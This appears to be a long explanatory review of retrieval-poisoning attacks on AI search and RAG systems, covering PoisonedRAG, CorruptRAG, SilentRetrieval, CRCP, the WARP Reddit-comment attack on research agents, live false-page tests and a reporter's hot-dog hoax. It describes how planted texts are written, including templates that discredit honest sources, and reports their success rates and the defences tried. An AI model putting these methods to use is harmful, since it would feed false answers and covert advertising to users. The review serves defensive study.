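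One of the test questions asked when the Apple iPhone SE came out. The correct answer is March 31, 2016, and the researchers chose April 15, 2015 as the false one. GPT-4 wrote three sentences that called April 15, 2015 a significant date in technology and said Apple introduced the iPhone SE that day. The black-box text was the question followed by those sentences. The white-box text had the same sentences after a garbled opening, "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded". GPT-4 gave the false date with either version in the corpus.

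The attack usually works best with both the question and the false sentences. On Natural Questions, copies of the question alone filled all five places in the model's input but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false sentences alone filled 48% of the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Together they filled 96% and succeeded 97% of the time. HotpotQA was an exception, as the false sentences alone succeeded on every question.

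### Five planted texts for five places

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). The main retriever, Contriever, passed five texts to the model. With five planted texts per question and Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. All of these models were released in 2023, and newer ones have replaced them.

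White-box access raised the attack's success rate for some models and lowered it for others. The researchers suspect that replacing tokens damages the text's meaning slightly, and that an intact question at the start of the text makes the model more likely to give the answer that follows.

The number of planted texts matters more. The attack planted as many texts as the system retrieved, so the model usually had no genuine text to compare them with. The model was also instructed to answer from the supplied texts. In a separate test, the researchers varied how many of the five texts were planted and measured how often the black-box attack succeeded.

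| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text still changed about half of the answers when four other texts accompanied it.

The reported success rates are slightly too high because any output containing the false answer counted as a success. In one such output, GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

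The attack succeeded less often against systems that do more than retrieve once and answer. Self-RAG and CRAG, two designs that assess the retrieved texts before using them, gave the false answer for between 73% and 87% of questions. ReAct, an early type of agent that runs its own searches, did so for 72%, 58% and 52% of questions on the three collections.

The researchers also tried four defences:

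- **Rewording the question before the search.** Success fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The planted text matches the question's meaning as well as its wording.
- **Removing exact duplicates.** This had no effect because GPT-4 words each text differently.
- **Retrieving more texts.** With 50 texts in the input, five of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions.
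- **Filtering out texts with high perplexity.** The researchers found that a filter strict enough to catch most planted texts would also reject many clean ones. However, they name cl100k_base as the model that calculated perplexity. That is OpenAI's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns them no probabilities, so it is unclear what the test measured.

### One planted text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that planting five texts per question takes a lot of work and is easy to notice. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one. They checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts contained the right answer, so five planted texts easily outnumber the correct ones.

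CorruptRAG makes up for the smaller number of planted texts by discrediting the honest ones. The planted text repeats the question, says that many outdated sources wrongly give what is actually the correct answer, and claims that the latest data confirm the false one. For the Kestrel filter, it would say that many outdated sources wrongly report that the filter doesn't remove lead, and that the latest data confirm it does. The attack exploits language models' tendency to trust recent information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can get it by asking the system beforehand.

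The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with one planted text per question.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 89% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% | 94% |

CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five. This suggests that additional honest texts don't weaken a false claim much if the planted text has already given a reason to dismiss them. The planted text follows a stock template that reads oddly, so a second version has a language model rewrite it as an ordinary passage. That version did about as well, with success rates of 85% to 95%, and is also meant to affect related questions. For example, a text claiming that we live in the 19th century should also change the answer to "Are we living in the 19th century?"

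A detector that used a language model to look for injected instructions caught 95% of ordinary prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts, which contain no command to detect. It also flagged 20% of clean texts.

### Several attackers and one question

Several attackers may target the same question, each with a different false answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven attack methods against one another in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In each round, they picked a question and at least two attackers at random and gave each attacker a different wrong answer. They then repeated the round with the answers swapped, so that no attacker benefited from a more believable answer.

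Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 73.8% of questions when it was the only attack and 7.6% when it competed with other attacks. The white-box version fell from 84.2% to 12.3%. Most of the loss happened at retrieval, where attacks with better-optimised text pushed PoisonedRAG's documents out of the results. Ben-Tov and Sharif's GASLITE held up best, falling from 87.2% to 57.7%. A method's success rate without competition did not predict how it would do against others. Adversarial Decoding, the readable attack described earlier, succeeded on only 49% of questions alone but consistently beat black-box PoisonedRAG in direct competition.

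Some of the decline occurs because attackers promoting incompatible answers can't all succeed. The decline doesn't necessarily make users safer, because an attacker may lose to another attacker's false answer rather than to the correct one.

### Fluent documents and larger collections

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes a white-box attack meant to make the planted document hard for a reader to spot. The attack takes the top-ranked genuine passage for the question and changes a few words at a time, keeping the passage close to the question and rejecting any change that pushes perplexity above a limit. A small language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, then adds a sentence with the false claim in the style of the passage. Each document takes about 15 minutes.

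Ten people with research experience in language processing rated 600 documents. They flagged 7.3% of genuine documents as suspicious, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's, and 83.3% of the gibberish passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method. With 150 documents of each kind, the gap between SilentRetrieval and genuine text could be due to chance. The PoisonedRAG documents in this study had an average perplexity of 413, against 28 for genuine text. Zou and colleagues had reported no such gap, so either their perplexity test failed to detect it or Qian's reimplementation produces worse text than the original.

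Qian also retested PoisonedRAG with one document per question and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 48.2% of the time and SilentRetrieval 57.5%. Both figures are probably too high, because the judge must have counted many answers that the planted text did not cause. A version of SilentRetrieval with no false claim still scored 21.3%, and the gibberish passages scored 38.4%, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured 1% for the same type of passage.

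SilentRetrieval's success rate fell as the collection grew, from 59.8% with 100,000 passages to 53.4% with one million and 41.5% with 21 million. Larger collections contain more honest passages that compete for a place in the results and contradict the planted one in the model's input. Zou and colleagues had seen no such decline when they tested PoisonedRAG on 21 million Wikipedia passages, where it succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. But they again planted five texts for five places, and a larger collection offers little protection if hardly any of its honest passages reach the model.

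SilentRetrieval's documents work better than gibberish on retrievers they weren't made for. Documents made for Contriever reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of questions on five other retrievers, two of them commercial. The attack often failed on questions about well-established constants such as the speed of light, which the model answered from its training.

### Chunking and reranking

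In the original tests, the planted text entered the index whole, and the retriever's ranking was final. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two steps that many deployed systems use. The researchers split documents into chunks of 128 to 512 characters, and a reranker reordered the retrieved chunks before the model received them. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. CRCP is an attack the researchers designed for this pipeline.

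| Collection | PoisonedRAG, retriever only | PoisonedRAG, with chunking and reranking | CRCP, with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88.2% | 13.3% | 92.2% |
| HotpotQA | 87.6% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| MS MARCO | 85.3% | 15.3% | 89.2% |

Five other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max from 2025, gave similar results. PoisonedRAG's success rate in the full pipeline did not exceed 17% on any model, and two other published attacks stayed below 37%.

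One reason, according to Nie and colleagues, is that chunking can separate the part of a document that matches the question from the part that carries the false answer. The other is that a reranker ranks passages that answer the question above those that merely resemble it. CRCP addresses both problems by putting the subject, the answer and the false claim in every chunk. GPT-4o writes a draft, and a program then revises it against several chunk sizes, shifted chunk boundaries and a substitute reranker. The attacker needs open-source models similar to the target's, but not the target's own models or its chunk size.

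Chunking and reranking weaken PoisonedRAG, but that doesn't show they are a dependable defence. At the larger chunk sizes, they barely reduce the success rate of an attacker who plans for them. With chunks of 128 characters, CRCP still succeeded on 80% to 85% of questions when the system embedded each chunk separately, as is usual, and on 70% to 77% when it embedded the whole document before dividing it.

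It is also hard to see why PoisonedRAG fell so far. The black-box iPhone text is about 220 characters long, so a 256-character chunk would hold all of it, and even the text's first 128 characters include both the question and the false date. It also answers the question directly, which is what a reranker is supposed to favour. In Qian's tests, adding a reranker lowered SilentRetrieval's success only from 57.5% to 46.8%, and an attacker who optimised for that reranker raised it to 51.2%. The documents that Nie and colleagues tested may have been longer than the originals. Their paper also reports inconsistent results for its own method, CRCP. The drop from removing the coherence term is 19 percentage points in the text but 49 in the table. PoisonedRAG's fall to around 15% needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

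### Knowing part of the question

Rewording the questions lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by only 6 to 12 percentage points in the original tests, even though its retrieval part is a copy of the question. Chen and colleagues found an even smaller effect when they optimised the competing attacks on five paraphrases of each question and tested them on five others. With no competing attack present, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 72.9% of the unseen paraphrases and 73.8% of the original questions.

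Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, assumed the attacker knew even less, only a few words of the question. They used two small public collections: SciFact, with 5,183 documents on scientific claims, and NFCorpus, with 3,633 on nutrition and medicine. For each question, they planted five documents and checked whether at least one reached the top ten results. The main retriever combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of comparing texts by topic.

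When the attacker knew the full question, one planted document was enough to reach the top ten for every SciFact question. The clearest test of partial knowledge used 162 SciFact questions with at least eight content words each. When the attacker knew two of those words, chosen at random, a planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. Knowing four words, about 40% of the content words on average, raised this to 89.5%. The rate with two words was higher on NFCorpus, at 84.8%, because those questions have only about 2.5 content words each, so two words are often the whole question.

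These figures cover retrieval only. With five planted documents, the top ten still included at least one relevant document for 54.7% of SciFact questions, down from 66.3% without the attack, so the model would often have had genuine evidence too. The collections are also hundreds of times smaller than those in the PoisonedRAG tests, and a document that matches only four words would have to outrank far more documents in a collection of millions. Sung and colleagues repeated the full-question test on a modern dense retriever, BGE-small, and again found a planted document in the top ten for every question in both collections. They did not test BGE-small with partial knowledge of the question.

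A system could reject documents that contain nearly all the words of a question. In these tests, such a filter removed every document that contained the full question, but it halved the quality of ordinary search results on NFCorpus, because good documents for a short query also contain its words.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The tests with paraphrases and partial wording suggest that an attacker who knows which fact people will ask about can succeed without knowing how they will phrase the question. That knowledge may help less when a user asks for a comparison or a recommendation, or when an agent splits the question into its own searches. The main tests used questions with one short correct answer, and the false answers were arbitrary. An attacker with a commercial or political motive might instead target a data void, where a single planted document would face less competition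 than in these tests.

The experimenters also put their texts straight into the index. An employee with access to a company's document store can do almost the same. On the open web, the attacker would have to get five pages indexed and ranked above established sites, and Google might still group the similar pages into one result. The format wouldn't stand out, since FAQ pages also consist of questions followed by short answers.

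Public wikis are in between. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That estimate comes from research on poisoning training datasets, which use snapshots of Wikipedia. A snapshot includes any false edit that is online when it is taken, even if an editor reverts the edit an hour later. A RAG system built on a snapshot would keep the edit until its next update, while one that searches the live site would lose it once the page was corrected and reindexed.

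## Comments on the Reddit threads that research agents keep returning to

On the open web, PoisonedRAG's attacker would have to get new pages indexed and ranked. An attacker can avoid that work by commenting on a page that already ranks. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this approach on deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a cited report from the results.

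When a research agent looks for the best Mexican food near Austin, its results may include the same thread from Reddit's Austin food community each time, even though people may word the question differently and the agent writes new searches on every run. Anyone with a Reddit account can usually comment on the thread.

### Which pages recur

The researchers define the recurrence of a page as the share of related questions for which an agent retrieves it:

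recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions on the topic

A thread that an agent retrieves for 4 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.36. Recurrence measures only retrieval, so the agent may still cut the thread for length or leave it out of the report.

The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software, dating apps and cancelling a subscription, through three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used the same Google search service, and GPT-4o mini wrote their text. User-generated content (UGC) here means pages on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia.

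| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| UGC share of retrieved pages | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| Reddit's share of the UGC pages | 70.7% | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Recurring UGC pages | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Topics with a recurring UGC page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

A page counted as recurring if an agent retrieved it for as few as two questions on the same topic. Some pages recurred far more often. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson. Recurrence also varied widely by topic. Of STORM's 163 recurring pages, 84 came up in questions about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service or Amazon Prime, and only one in questions about weight-loss supplements.

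These figures don't describe web searches in general, because the researchers picked subjects on which they expected agents to use community advice and manipulation to be worthwhile. Each subject had only one to three starting questions, and GPT-5.1 wrote ten rewordings of each question. The test therefore mostly shows that rewording a question doesn't change the pages much. It is weaker evidence on whether different questions about the same subject lead to the same page.

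For commercial agents, the researchers could see only the sources cited in the finished reports. User-generated content (UGC) made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). In every topic, Gemini cited at least one UGC page repeatedly, and it cited one video on cancelling Xfinity 19 times. OpenAI's agent may retrieve little UGC, or it may read such pages without citing them.

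### From a comment to a recommendation

The attack, called WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), has three stages. The attacker first runs searches for questions on a topic and notes which editable pages keep appearing. Next, the attacker writes a short passage that promotes something and is relevant to the whole topic. Finally, the attacker posts it as a comment or an edit. The attacker needs no access to the agent, its retriever or its language model.

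The researchers considered it unethical to post false recommendations on the live web, so they simulated the last stage. Their software intercepted each agent's search results and added the planted text only when the results included a target page.

In one run, researchers added a 12-word sentence recommending Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist, to the search result for an Austin food thread. Co-STORM's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine" and linked to the thread.

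The main test used snippets, the extracts of about 25 words that accompany search results. Reddit blocks the simple page requests these agents make, so they normally get only the snippet. The researchers added about 13 words to each target snippet. This assumes the planted comment would appear there, but a search engine shows only part of a long thread, which might never include a new comment.

### Exposure, citation and mention

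The researchers recorded three outcomes. Exposure means that the agent received the planted text, citation means that the report cited the target page, and mention means that the report named the promoted product or service. A report can cite the page without naming the product. No report named the product without exposure, so

share of reports with a mention = exposure rate × mention rate given exposure

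With one target page per topic, STORM received the planted text in 76.2% of runs and named the product in 48.6% of those, or about 37% of all reports. The 76.2% is how often the retrieval condition described earlier was met, and the 48.6% is how often the generation condition was met once the text had been retrieved.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, one target page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
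| Citation given exposure | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention in all reports, one target page | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mention in all reports, three target pages | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Mention in all reports, a whole subreddit or forum | 40.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the planted text. In the results, those figures cover only runs in which the agent was exposed to that text, and they measure how often the report mentioned the fictional product. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the product.

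Two features of the test probably raised these rates. The researchers chose the target pages from records of each agent's searches, whereas an attacker targeting a commercial agent would have to guess from ordinary search results. They also gave the model that wrote the planted text 80% of the questions on each topic. The published rates combine those questions with the ones held back, so they don't show separately how well the text works on wordings the model never saw.

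The three agents differ in how they select material. Co-STORM adds every retrieved snippet to its notes, so exposure always led to a citation. STORM simulates conversations from several perspectives, some of which leave out the planted text. It also retrieves the most pages, which helps explain its high exposure. OmniThink splits its sources into pieces and uses only the three pieces most similar to each section of the report, which often excludes the planted text. Targeting a whole subreddit or forum raised OmniThink's exposure to 86.4%, but the mention rate among exposed reports fell to 23.1%, so the product appeared in slightly fewer reports than with a single target page.

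Both factors vary by topic. The muscle-building and weight-loss topics had almost no exposure because few UGC pages recurred in their results. When exposed, the agents named a fictional roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports but a fictional cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that an unfamiliar towing firm fits naturally into a list of alternatives to the American Automobile Association, while language models are more cautious about naming an unknown coin. They did not test that explanation. Some topics also had only 11 questions, so a single report can move a rate by nine percentage points or more.

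A separate test on the Xfinity topic varied the length of the planted text. With about eight words, Co-STORM named the fictional cancellation service in 15% of exposed runs and STORM in 43%. With about 21 words, the rates were 100% and 89%, and longer text did not raise them further. With about 13 words, they were 72% and 67%, although the main test had found 41% and 44% for the same topic and length. The gap between the two tests suggests that the exact wording, or chance, has a considerable effect.

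### Whole threads instead of snippets

Some commercial systems can read full Reddit pages, so the researchers also gave the agents whole threads from an archive. They added about 130 words of planted text to the end of threads with a median length of about 1,000 words, and targeted three pages per topic. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved.

When exposed to the planted text, Co-STORM named the product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. The researchers compare these rates with those from the snippet test on one target page and find only modest declines. The snippet test on three pages is a closer match, and the rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower than in that test, even though the planted text was ten times as long. Across all runs, 18% to 31% of reports named the product, compared with 33% to 46% when the agents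 received snippets. The lower range is probably the better estimate for a real comment, because it doesn't depend on a search engine choosing the comment for the snippet.

A comment at the end of a thread is poorly placed, but an attacker could use fake accounts to vote it up. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit's own AI search feature, Reddit Answers, by submitting 10,000 questions three times each. The feature strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and that replied directly to the original post, which suggests that the fake votes would help. It also selected formal, directive language more often than accounts of personal experience, so a comment that tells people what to buy may have an advantage. However, Reddit Answers is a different system from the three agents, and the audit didn't involve planted comments.

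### Supplements and the moderators' complaints

After a draft of the WARP paper appeared, the researchers learned that moderators of a Reddit community were already dealing with such attacks. In response, they tested WARP on 460 questions about peptides, anti-ageing drugs and similar compounds with little evidence behind them. A language model rewrote the questions from Reddit posts asking whether to take a compound or whether it was safe.

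The planted text was written like a user's own experience. It described being disappointed by the compound in question, switching to a fictional one, and noticing more energy and better recovery. Co-STORM received the text for 99 questions, cited it for 97, and named the fictional compound in 46 reports, 10% of the total.

The total is low because exposure was only 21.5%. Once Co-STORM had the text, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to its average in the main test. The researchers call these mentions recommendations, but counted them by searching for the compound's name. In their published example, the report says that some users switched to the compound for better results, which is weaker than advising the reader to take it. Exposure may also be higher than it would be for ordinary users' questions, because each test question began as a Reddit post and searching for it may lead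 back to Reddit.

Moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers were posting there to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) adds that those discussions moved to weekly threads. The WARP paper says the change followed publicity about its first draft. But 404 Media reported the ban about a week before it published its article on the research, and the moderators blamed the companies and a surge of interest in peptides.

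In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, a moderator describes a post by a supposedly ordinary user who asked for advice on cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After the post attracted comments, the user added a link to the app. The moderator believes that the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments. This is good evidence that companies are trying to plant content, but nobody has shown that these posts changed a chatbot's answer.

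Moderators have little evidence for judging a single comment. Zhang told 404 Media that the planted text is hard to distinguish from a real user's, since people do recommend restaurants to one another. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Enforcing them on a forum still involves judging whether a comment is genuine. Reddit's spokesperson said that the company had been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and would ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. The WARP researchers did not measure how long planted comments survive moderation. A comment removed within an hour may never reach a search index, so the success rates apply only to comments that stay up long enough to be indexed.

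### The researchers' tests of defences

The simplest defence is to ignore all user-generated content. The researchers blocked all eight platforms in Co-STORM and reran the 176 questions. The agent didn't search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26.

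The paper concludes that blocking user-generated content degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 in the score is weak evidence for that. The researchers point out that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and depends little on which sources it used. A report on dating apps could lose every first-hand account and still score well. The test therefore leaves it uncertain how much blocking harms the reports. Blocking also misses any site outside the list that accepts public contributions.

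A second defence is to have a language model screen the retrieved text. The researchers estimated that screening every snippet of user-generated content would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They did not test how accurately the screening would identify planted text.

The researchers tested filters based on three measures of fluency, using 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. Such filters catch the gibberish passages described earlier, but here the snippets with planted text were slightly more fluent than the ordinary ones. A filter that rejects improbable text would therefore remove genuine comments first and keep the advertising. Rejecting the more fluent text instead wouldn't help much, because even the best measure would rank a planted snippet as more fluent than an ordinary one only about 68% of the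 time, where guessing would give 50%.

The last defence is to check the finished report. The researchers compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. They conclude that comparing outputs doesn't reveal the attack. But the baseline is too easy. Two clean reports on the same question would be a better one, because they should resemble each other more than reports on different questions do. Even so, one added sentence changes little in a report of about 550 words, and a real defender wouldn't have a clean copy for comparison.

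All the attack tests used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the reports. Current models may be better at detecting that a product appears in only one comment, or they may be just as likely to repeat it. The researchers couldn't test Gemini Deep Research or OpenAI Deep Research, because that would have required publishing the false text.

### Publishing where the system says it looks

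In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) did publish false text and then questioned commercial systems about it. Their premise is that AI assistants list their sources so that users can check the answers, but the list also shows an attacker where to publish. If an assistant often cites LinkedIn, Reddit or Wikipedia, the attacker can post there without knowing anything about the assistant's retriever.

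WARP promotes a chosen product on a chosen topic, whereas Choi and colleagues try to make a system less accurate in general, so they don't need to predict any question. Their program collects documents from a source and breaks each into simple statements, such as "this person founded that firm". It negates the statements, swaps some of the names between them, and has a language model write a new document from them. The false document keeps much of the original's vocabulary, which helps it rank in keyword search. The researchers expected dense retrievers to return it too, because earlier work had found that they favour text written by language models.

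They first tested the method offline by writing false versions of a growing share of a collection's documents and adding them to the collection. With Llama 3.1 writing the answers, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% when Contriever was the retriever but by only about 2% to 4% with the other retrievers. On Natural Questions, it fell by about 10% with BM25 and 2% to 5% with the others. The effect is small for an attack that requires falsifying documents in bulk.

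The effects in the live test were much larger for one kind of subject. The researchers invented several people, published pages about them on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and confirmed that ChatGPT and Perplexity answered five questions about each correctly. They then published contradictory pages. They did the same for rare species, which already had genuine pages about them.

| Subject | System | Answers that used a false page | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
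|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Invented people | Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species | ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

The researchers created their own data voids by inventing people, and they wrote both the true and the false pages about them, so no independent source could settle the contradiction. The results for rare species are more informative about real subjects, and there accuracy fell by only 15 percentage points. Some of that drop may not come from false answers. In one of the researchers' examples of a successful attack, Perplexity's answer was that its sources disagreed about the shape of a frog's snout, which was true after the attack.

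The live test shows that text posted on an ordinary public platform can reach ChatGPT and Perplexity and change their answers, which WARP's simulation could not show. The test also put false pages on sites that other people use. Choi and colleagues said they would remove the pages after submitting the paper.

### How much AI search relies on Reddit

The value of a planted Reddit comment depends on how often AI systems read Reddit, and the available figures have changed sharply within months. Most of these figures come from companies that sell tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Peec AI's *Most cited domains in AI search* ranks Reddit first among 30 million sources cited by five AI services in the United States in March 2026. According to data from Ahrefs, a marketing software company, reported in Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026), ChatGPT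 cited Reddit in about one of every five answers that month but only one of every 43 by late September. Citations of Wikipedia fell from one in seven answers to one in 35, while official bodies and other original sources gained.

Much of the fall seems to have happened in August. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) cites data from the tracking company Promptwatch showing that Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations dropped from 3.83% to 0.52% within weeks. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection, but the Ahrefs figures make a real decline more likely. A similar drop happened a year earlier. Semrush, another marketing software company, found Reddit in close to 60% of ChatGPT's responses in early August 2025 and around 10% by mid-September. The share later recovered at least partly, so the current low may not last either.

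Google's AI answers changed less in August 2026. Promptwatch measured falls of 11% in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, and 31% in AI Mode, its conversational search. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), an academic audit, found that AI Overviews cited Reddit for 7% of queries, while Google's ordinary results included it for 42%. A thread that ranks well in ordinary search may therefore be missing from the AI answer.

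Counting citations also underestimates how many pages a system reads. Ahrefs analysed 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts and found that ChatGPT cited only about half of the pages it retrieved (Linehan, 2026, *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*). It often retrieved Reddit pages but rarely cited them (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows*).

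ChatGPT's use of Reddit citations varied widely between two conversations recorded in August 2026. In Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, a search marketer describes asking ChatGPT for tips on selling through the marketplace Whatnot. ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name, and six of the answer's eight citations were to its threads. When the marketer asked about live chat software, ChatGPT retrieved 84 Reddit threads and cited none. A planted comment could have influenced the second answer without giving the user a link to check. The marketer guesses that Reddit gets cited where practical knowledge exists only in a single community, which would also make that community an obvious target.

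*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) classified 61 of 520 Reddit pages cited by AI systems (about 12%) as AI-generated. These pages weren't necessarily planted, since people also use AI to write honest posts.

Engadget's *Reddit will force users to log in* reports that Reddit plans to require an account to view its content, partly to protect its data, starting with tests outside the United States. This could shut out agents that read Reddit's public pages. Companies with licensing deals might keep their access, and Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google have such deals. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said discussions about the Google deal were under way.

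## A reporter's false article, page optimisation for AI answers and Google's spam rule

If nobody else has written about a question, an attacker doesn't need a popular thread to comment on. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his little-visited personal website. It gave the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain ranked himself first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had let him use their names. The job took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

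### One page and no competition

In the Scientific American podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were presenting the article's contents as fact to anyone who asked about the subject. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews all repeated the claim, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Claude may have found the article and rejected it, or never retrieved it. Some chatbots noted at first that the article might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, and they then accepted the article.

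The question had to be about technology journalists eating hot dogs, or something very close to it. Hardly anyone was asking that, and Gizmodo points out that Google's search data for the topic are a flat line. Chatbots search the web when their training data hold no answer, and here the web had only Germain's page. The question was therefore a data void, with no other page to compete with his for retrieval or contradict it in the model's input.

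Unlike the laboratory attacks, this page got through crawling, indexing, retrieval and generation on public products, and Germain needed no special method. But he gave no success rate, so the experiment doesn't establish how often each system repeated the claim or how much the wording of the question mattered. He repeated the experiment with an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host searched for that topic during the interview, Google's AI Overview named two of the officers Germain had made up.

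A rival, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, published an article that put her first in a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking a claim can make it more likely to be retrieved, because the correction contains the same names and phrases.

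Germain expects AI answers to be reliable on subjects such as Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, and less reliable on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news. He also found companies using the same trick for medical products and financial advice. He cited a study he did not name in which, about 44% of the time, ChatGPT's sources for "best" product questions included a company's own list that ranked the company first.

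### Rewriting pages that the model already has

Most commercial questions already have more pages answering them than Germain's did, so a company usually has to compete for space in the answer. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" for this kind of work. They wanted to help website owners, who lose visitors when an assistant summarises their pages and the reader never clicks through.

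For each of 1,000 test questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results and had a language model rewrite one of them in one of nine ways. They measured a source's visibility by the length and position of the sentences that cited it:

visibility = Σ over sentences citing the source of (words × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / words in the answer

The exponential gives early sentences more weight. In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about twice as much as the last if both are the same length. The researchers then scaled the five sources' scores to add up to 100, so an equal share is 20.

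| Change to the page | Share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| More keywords from the question | 17.7 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 |
| Added references | 24.6 |
| More fluent writing | 24.7 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 |

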